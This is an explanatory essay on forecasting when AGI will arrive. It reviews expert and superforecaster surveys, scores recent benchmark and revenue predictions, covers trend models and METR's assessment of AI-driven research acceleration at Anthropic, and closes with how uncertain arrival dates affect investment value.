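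Asking when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists makes the question possible to score, but it also requires panelists to predict other people's opinions. Such questions are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's first results, misdescribed the answers to one of them, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed the error.

The panel expects more from AI than it used to. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and farming at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

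### Scoring the recent forecasts

It is too early to score forecasts of AGI in 2050, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of them in October. He found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Events they predicted in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

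In a survey around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, made a second set of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored them. Here are some results from both reviews, along with the panel's time-horizon forecast. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

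| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Newsletter readers | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Newsletter readers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
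| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's predictions for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most people's. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and AI got most of the way there more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted 60% or more for 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

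"Almost everyone" is an exaggeration, though. The newsletter readers' forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, predicting 62% when the best model scored 82%. Many had expected companies to avoid publishing a high score that made their models look dangerous. The readers overestimated progress on one version of the SWE-bench programming test, predicting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. They were unusually interested in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

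The time-horizon forecasts were also closer to the outcome than Todd suggests. He writes that most people expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. That result beat the public's median forecast of 3 hours but fell just short of the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5, though more than seven months of the year remained. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which he thought was on track in October.

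### Why the benchmark forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

One way to allow for this is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds rose from about 0.02 to 0.69, which is roughly five doublings. Nine more months at that rate would have taken the score to about 91%, close to the 94% that AI actually reached. Adding 39 percentage points a year instead would have given 70%.

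But the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, with a FrontierMath score of 24%. If the starting score is 24% instead of 2%, the odds only slightly more than doubled during 2025, and the same method predicts 55% for September 2026. A sensible forecaster could therefore have predicted either 55% or 91%, depending on whether they counted the o3 announcement as part of 2024's progress or 2025's.

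Forecasters made similar mistakes before 2025. Participants in a tournament that began in 2022 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters underestimated the models most. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in another contest also underestimated performance on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of AI papers.

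The long surveys have a better record on some questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what had happened six years later and found that the researchers had been about right over the 32 milestones as a whole. Errors in both directions can cancel out in the total, so they may still have been wrong about individual milestones.

### The famous mathematical problem

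The worst miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a model's solution to Navier–Stokes, and in November Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

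In the same survey, the median date for HLMI, when machines outperform people at every task, was 2042. That is twelve years before the median date for a machine solving a famous mathematical problem. The two forecasts are strange together but don't strictly contradict each other, because people hadn't solved most of these problems either, and a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail. As with tasks and occupations, researchers gave a later date when they had something specific and difficult in mind.

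AI Impacts splits its task questions among respondents, so each question went to only about 250 people in 2023. The 2054 date probably also comes from a small part of the sample. But random error in a small sample can't plausibly explain a 28-year miss, especially since expert forecasters with stronger incentives to be right were also surprised.

### Where slow forecasts were right

Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone predicted. The newsletter readers had an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress overall than occurred, yet it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when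 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The exception may be Todd, whose forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could turn out too high.

Most forecasters didn't expect AI to have large effects on employment or GDP by now, and it hasn't had them. This is compatible with the revenue figures. Revenue of $100 billion a year is remarkable for two young companies, but the US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, about 300 times as much. AI revenue could double several more times before it was clearly visible in national statistics.

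The newsletter readers also overestimated public concern about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Some had expected job losses to cause a surge of concern.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The employment and GDP results fit that description well, but revenue doesn't, because customers paid for AI sooner than either group expected.

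### Do errors on benchmarks mean errors on AGI dates?

Someone who underestimated benchmark scores should probably expect AGI sooner than before. How much sooner depends on why they expected it late.

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 thought AI would take ten years to master the hardest benchmarks and another ten to become reliable enough to do whole jobs, putting AGI in 2045. If AI masters the benchmarks in two years, the date moves to 2037. It moves even earlier only if whatever sped up the first stage also speeds up the second. A colleague who expected the benchmarks to take two years and reliability another thirty has been right so far, and has no reason to change a forecast of 2057.

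Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters who disagree in this way: Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker measure of progress towards AGI than Lifland does, so a surprising score gives Erdil less reason to change his date.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that one year of benchmark forecasts can't settle who is right about AGI. The survey also provides little evidence about people who expect AGI in 2060, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

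How accurate forecasts look also depends on when they are reviewed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' public AGI dates. These tended to move earlier during 2023 and 2024 and later during 2025, when only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A review in late 2025 might well have concluded that people had been too excited, whereas Todd's review came after a year of fast progress. His questions are also related. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low, so they amount to fewer independent mistakes than they seem.

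The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since the first. If researchers had been taking all the available evidence into account, the direction of each change should have been unpredictable. But three changes in a row would go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, and the first change was only one year. The next survey won't necessarily give an earlier date, though the researchers in the last one hadn't yet seen anything from 2025 or 2026.

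Recent errors are least useful for judging the later stages of the forecast. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both put AGI about twenty years later. They may be overestimating the time from reliable programming to every kind of office work, but no benchmark result has yet tested that part of their forecast.

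## What dates do trend models give, and what if AI speeds up its own development?

Most survey respondents guess a date directly, whereas a trend model calculates one from a quantity that people have measured for a while, its expected growth rate, and the level it must reach before the milestone arrives. Critics can therefore argue about each part separately. In August 2026 the forecasters behind one of the most detailed models gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for an Automated Coder. In November they said that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their minds mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development at Anthropic.

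### Models based on compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used several biological comparisons to estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network to match the human brain. The lowest estimate was roughly the amount of calculation a brain does between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the calculation nervous systems did over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and spending would grow, and worked out when somebody could afford each amount. The median date was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022.

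The weak point of trend models is their estimate of how much compute AGI requires. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold error in that requirement moves the date by only two years. But Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of the requirement differed by a factor of more than a quadrillion, which is over 15 years of growth even at that pace.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, also tracks effective compute. It uses the performance of current AI, rather than comparisons with brains, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The estimate originally relied on METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue.

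### Extrapolating the time horizon

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one year. He also estimated that AI systems' time horizon was doubling every four months, according to the AI Futures Project.

Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, had an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If a year means 2,000 working hours, reaching a one-year horizon would take 9.3 doublings. At four months each, they would take 37 months, which gives a date of May 2029. Requiring a three-year horizon instead adds only six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching a one-year horizon takes 25 months and the date is May 2028.

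So a small change in the shape of the curve matters more than a threefold change in the target. Lifland and colleagues say people strongly disagree about this shape and get vastly different dates as a result. They also doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, since an AI could do very long tasks and still lack a skill that a software company needs.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

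Coding uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model's makers subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the number of months that uplift minus 1 takes to double. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

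| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the median threshold in the full AI Futures Model. This threshold changes the date by less than four months, so forecasters don't need to know exactly how large an uplift an Automated Coder would give. They do need to know how much AI helps today, because the difference between 1.2 and 4 changes the date by 20 months.

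### How much does AI help programmers today?

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is an experiment, but these have become difficult to run. METR paid developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it, and the results suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. In a February 2026 update, METR said the true figure was probably higher. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and AI probably helps these developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long people spent on a task when they were running several AI agents at once.

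Surveys have the opposite problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity uplift of 4x from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

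METR (2026) also ran its own survey, and warned that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In an earlier review, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, saying the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

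Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a reasonable compromise between an experiment that was probably biased downwards and surveys that were probably biased upwards. The growth rate may be more reliable than the level. Anthropic staff's average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If staff overstated that amount by the same factor both times, the growth rate is still correct. Taken at face value, the answers imply a doubling time of two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months out of respect for two colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

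### Extrapolating revenue

The third method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. So far, a leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this curve and guess a company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the predicted date by about 15 months.

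Revenue is public and hard to fake, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Combined revenue growth can also rise without any company growing faster, because the fastest-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

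Two companies with constant growth rates can produce this kind of acceleration. If each starts with $10 billion in revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue rises 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster company makes up more of the total.

### The August forecasts

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but they admit they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

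Each then combined the methods and adjusted the result by judgement. These are their dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

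The three nearly agree on how soon it could happen but differ by four decades on how long it might take, mostly because they trust the model to different degrees. In April 2025, an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but slightly harder milestone. Lifland suspected that the model was missing something, said 2030 instead, and by August 2026 thought that adjustment had been right.

### How the forecasters' dates have moved

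The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
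| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Some early entries in the table are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is based on his estimate of a 30% chance that machines would match people by 2040. But both forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so neither has simply kept AGI a fixed number of years away.

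When covering the later dates, several newspapers attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was showing results based on Lifland's assumptions.

Forecasters can also check their dates by comparing a detailed scenario with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

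In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, about 20 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 31 months, until late 2027, and at 75% it would take 27 months, until mid-2027. The scenario reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen in mid-2029.

The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated coding uplift "behind" mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025. The average also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions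 instead of categories would have given 75% in February. They were grading their own work, but they published each prediction and result so that others could check them.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If AI makes them faster, they find better methods sooner, and the next AI helps them even more. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

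AI can speed up its own development only so much while people still do an essential part of the work. Suppose AI makes 60% of research work ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so research is 2.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise this above 2.5 times. If people's share falls from 40% to 10%, the limit rises to 10 times. AI could therefore automate most research tasks with only a modest effect on the pace of progress, then speed it up much more by automating the last few.

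Once AI does all the research, the result depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Let A be the amount of research AI can do with a fixed supply of compute. Let r be the number of times A doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Then

growth rate of A = k × A^(1 − 1/r)

where k is a constant. If r is less than 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential. If r is greater than 1, every improvement speeds up the next. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months, the equation gives:

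| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so the equation must stop applying at some point. It still shows that progress could become extremely fast before a shortage of chips, electricity or data slowed it down.

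Nobody knows r precisely, partly because estimates of how quickly AI methods improve differ widely. If the best new methods, like the transformer, help more at larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed supply of compute would benefit less from them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including training compute, the efficiency of its methods and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and had done about 15 interviews. In passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

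The main public evidence is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This acceleration is in addition to the industry-wide speed-up in 2024 that Epoch AI found, because METR's baseline period began at about the time of that earlier change.

Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October, The Indian Express reports.

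METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR had to rely on interviews, surveys and internal data, and on ruling out other explanations.

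The staff's estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Some gap is to be expected even if the answers are honest. Suppose progress grows with the 0.4 power of research labour, because it also depends on compute. Making the staff 12 times as productive would then speed up progress by a factor of 2.7, and a 1.7-fold speedup would require making them about 3.8 times as productive.

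METR gave reasons why its overall estimate could be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to "messy" ones. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But automating more research could speed up progress further.

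Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

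METR was free to publish its conclusions and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also contradicted Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. These are good reasons to take the estimate seriously, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement far more than usual.

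### The November 2026 forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out five days after METR's report. All of its forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

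The calculation starts with how much AI itself has sped up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario can be ahead on some measures and behind on others, but this measure matters most for its later part, in which AI speeds up its own development.

They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

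| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

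Many forecasters consider research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, the main thing that people still contribute. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The method based on staff reports could instead give a date that is too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The last row deserves the least weight. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and the other versions gave even lower chances. When something so unlikely seems to have happened, the model or the measurement must be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the measurement assumes that both are right, and it selects the small minority in which AI progress was about to take off. Lifland and colleagues also ran the model with simulations required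 to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which gave later dates. They looked into why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

The forecast also depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. At the bottom of the range, progress is 1.3 times as fast. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, so AI alone makes progress only 1.24 times as fast. That is barely more than the forecast's assumed speed-up for May, and it would give much less reason to expect an automated researcher in 2027. Nearly all of these methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't show that the data is right.

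Others reacted less strongly. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argued that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. Cotra, who had read METR's report as a colleague, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

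Paul Christiano's reaction attracted attention because he had long argued that AI would become powerful gradually. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Christiano is warning about what could happen, not giving a median date for AGI. His new view also contradicts his earlier one less than it seems to, because the intermediate steps he expects could follow one another quickly.

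These forecasts also assume that nobody slows development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR's estimate for October shows no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by then. If companies or governments do slow development, AGI could come later than forecast, and the delay would not show that the trend models were wrong.

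### Compute, data and experiments that take time

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. Allowing for this delayed their projected takeoff, the period between automated coding and superintelligence. They had projected that it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Some of the help from AI would therefore only make up for slower growth in compute and human researchers.

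METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a shortage of better methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available, but METR wasn't confident in its assessment, which it had changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether METR missed something. And because the assessment covers only 12 months, it is of limited use for AGI forecasts that depend on what happens in 2029.

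Data could become a problem sooner for some abilities than for others. One assumption in the August model was that data would improve in step with methods. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would move the dates a little later, at least where AI can't generate good enough training data for itself.

Some experiments also can't be hurried. Suppose people spend eight weeks designing and coding an experiment, then wait four weeks for the training run to finish. If AI does the design and coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.8 weeks instead of 12, which is 2.5 times as fast. Further improvements in the AI can't make the project more than three times as fast as it was originally unless the training run is also shortened.

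Researchers can partly avoid the wait by running smaller experiments or several at once. A twofold acceleration is also well within the limit in this example, so waiting times are a better argument against a tenfold acceleration than against the one METR reported. In August the forecasters began simulating the training run that a company needs before it can use a new method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their simulations. Halstead went further, giving a 25% chance that unknown delays of this kind would make the step from an Automated Coder to AGI take at least six months.

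### From automated research to AGI

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting its researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. An extrapolation to 2027 assumes that AI will gain this ability at about the recent rate of progress, even though the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

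Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Anthropic's Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on research-taste problems with checkable answers. That supports an early date. But many of a research leader's decisions have no checkable answer at the time, such as whether to spend a year on an approach that has failed so far.

A Superhuman AI Researcher wouldn't necessarily be AGI, but the November forecasters expect AGI to follow quickly because the AI could research its own weaknesses. This works best when a weakness shows up in a test that a computer can score, and METR's evidence of acceleration comes from tasks that a computer can score.

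How much an automated researcher should change a forecast of AGI therefore depends on what the forecaster thinks is causing the delay. Suppose two people expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027 and, before accounting for faster research, expected AGI twenty years after that. The first thought AI needed twenty more years of research at the old pace. If automation makes research ten times faster, those twenty years become two, and AGI arrives at the end of 2029. The second thought it would take twenty years to collect data from workplaces, where each attempt at a job can take months to succeed or fail. Faster research would help design the systems that collect the data, but most of the wait would remain.

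## How does an uncertain arrival date change what an investment is worth?

An investor can value an investment that depends on AGI without deciding which forecaster is right, by working out its value for each possible arrival date and averaging the results. If the investment pays out when AGI arrives, however long that takes, uncertainty about the date can raise its value, because early dates add more value than late ones remove. Equipment that wears out within a few years is much riskier, since a one-year delay can turn a profit into a loss. Waiting for more information can be worth more than investing immediately, unless rivals get ahead in the meantime. The investment examples below use invented numbers and an interest rate of 10% a year.

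### Averaging over the possible dates

Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At 10% interest, 37 cents invested now grows to a dollar in ten years, so a dollar due in ten years has a present value of 37 cents. A dollar paid after T years has a present value of e^(−rT) dollars, where r is the interest rate. At 10%, a payment in 2030 is worth about 20 times as much as the same payment in 2060.

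Suppose an investment pays 1 on the day AGI arrives. If AGI is certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the investment is worth 0.37. If AGI instead has the same chance of arriving every year, the average of e^(−rT) over all the possible dates is

value = λ ÷ (λ + r)

where λ is the yearly rate of arrival. An average wait of ten years means that λ is 0.1, and the investment is worth 0.50. That is about a third more than before, although the average wait hasn't changed.

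The extra value comes from the early dates. If AGI arrives in five years instead of ten, the payment is worth 0.24 more. If it takes fifteen years, the payment is worth only 0.14 less, and the loss can't exceed 0.37 however late AGI arrives. But uncertainty raises the value only if it adds early dates as well as late ones. With even odds of ten years and thirty years, the payment is worth 0.21.

The invented forecast in the first section, which had six possible dates from 2028 to 2080, shows how misleading a single date can be. Counting from 2026, the same investment is worth:

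| Date used | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode, 2029 | 0.74 |
| Median, 2034 | 0.45 |
| Mean, 2043 | 0.18 |
| All six dates, averaged | 0.43 |

The median happens to come close here, but it won't always. Changing the last date from 2080 to "never" lowers the value of the investment by less than 0.001. At this interest rate, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034 matters much more to investors than whether it takes fifty years or proves impossible.

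### Equipment that wears out

A computer chip can't wait indefinitely for AGI. Suppose chips last five years and earn 1 unit a year, but only once AGI has arrived. Chips bought today are worth:

| When AGI arrives | Value of the chips |
|---|---|
| Today | 3.93 |
| In 2 years, for certain | 2.12 |
| In 3 years, for certain | 1.34 |
| In 5 years or more, for certain | 0 |
| Same chance every year, average wait of 10 years | 0.77 |

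A delay from two years to three cuts the value of the chips by 37%, because they lose one of their three earning years. The same delay cuts the value of the single payment by less than 10%. Someone who paid 1.5 for the chips would make a profit if AGI came in two years and a loss if it came in three, although few forecasters would consider a one-year error serious.

Uncertainty still helps the buyer, because AGI might arrive early. The chips would be worthless if AGI were certain to take ten years, but with a constant yearly chance of arrival they are worth 0.77. That is only a fifth of what new chips would be worth on the day AGI arrives, and there is a 61% chance that the buyer's chips will wear out before then.

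Real chips can earn money from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. If the chips in this example earned 0.3 a year until then, that would add 0.95 to their value under the constant chance, which is more than AGI contributes. A company with enough customers today can therefore justify buying chips even if it expects AGI to be late. A company that needs revenue from AGI to cover the cost has a reason to wait, especially as computing gets cheaper. At the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a buyer who waits two years gets more than twice as much computing power for the same money. Land, buildings and power lines last for decades, so their owners lose far less if AGI is late.

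### When waiting beats investing

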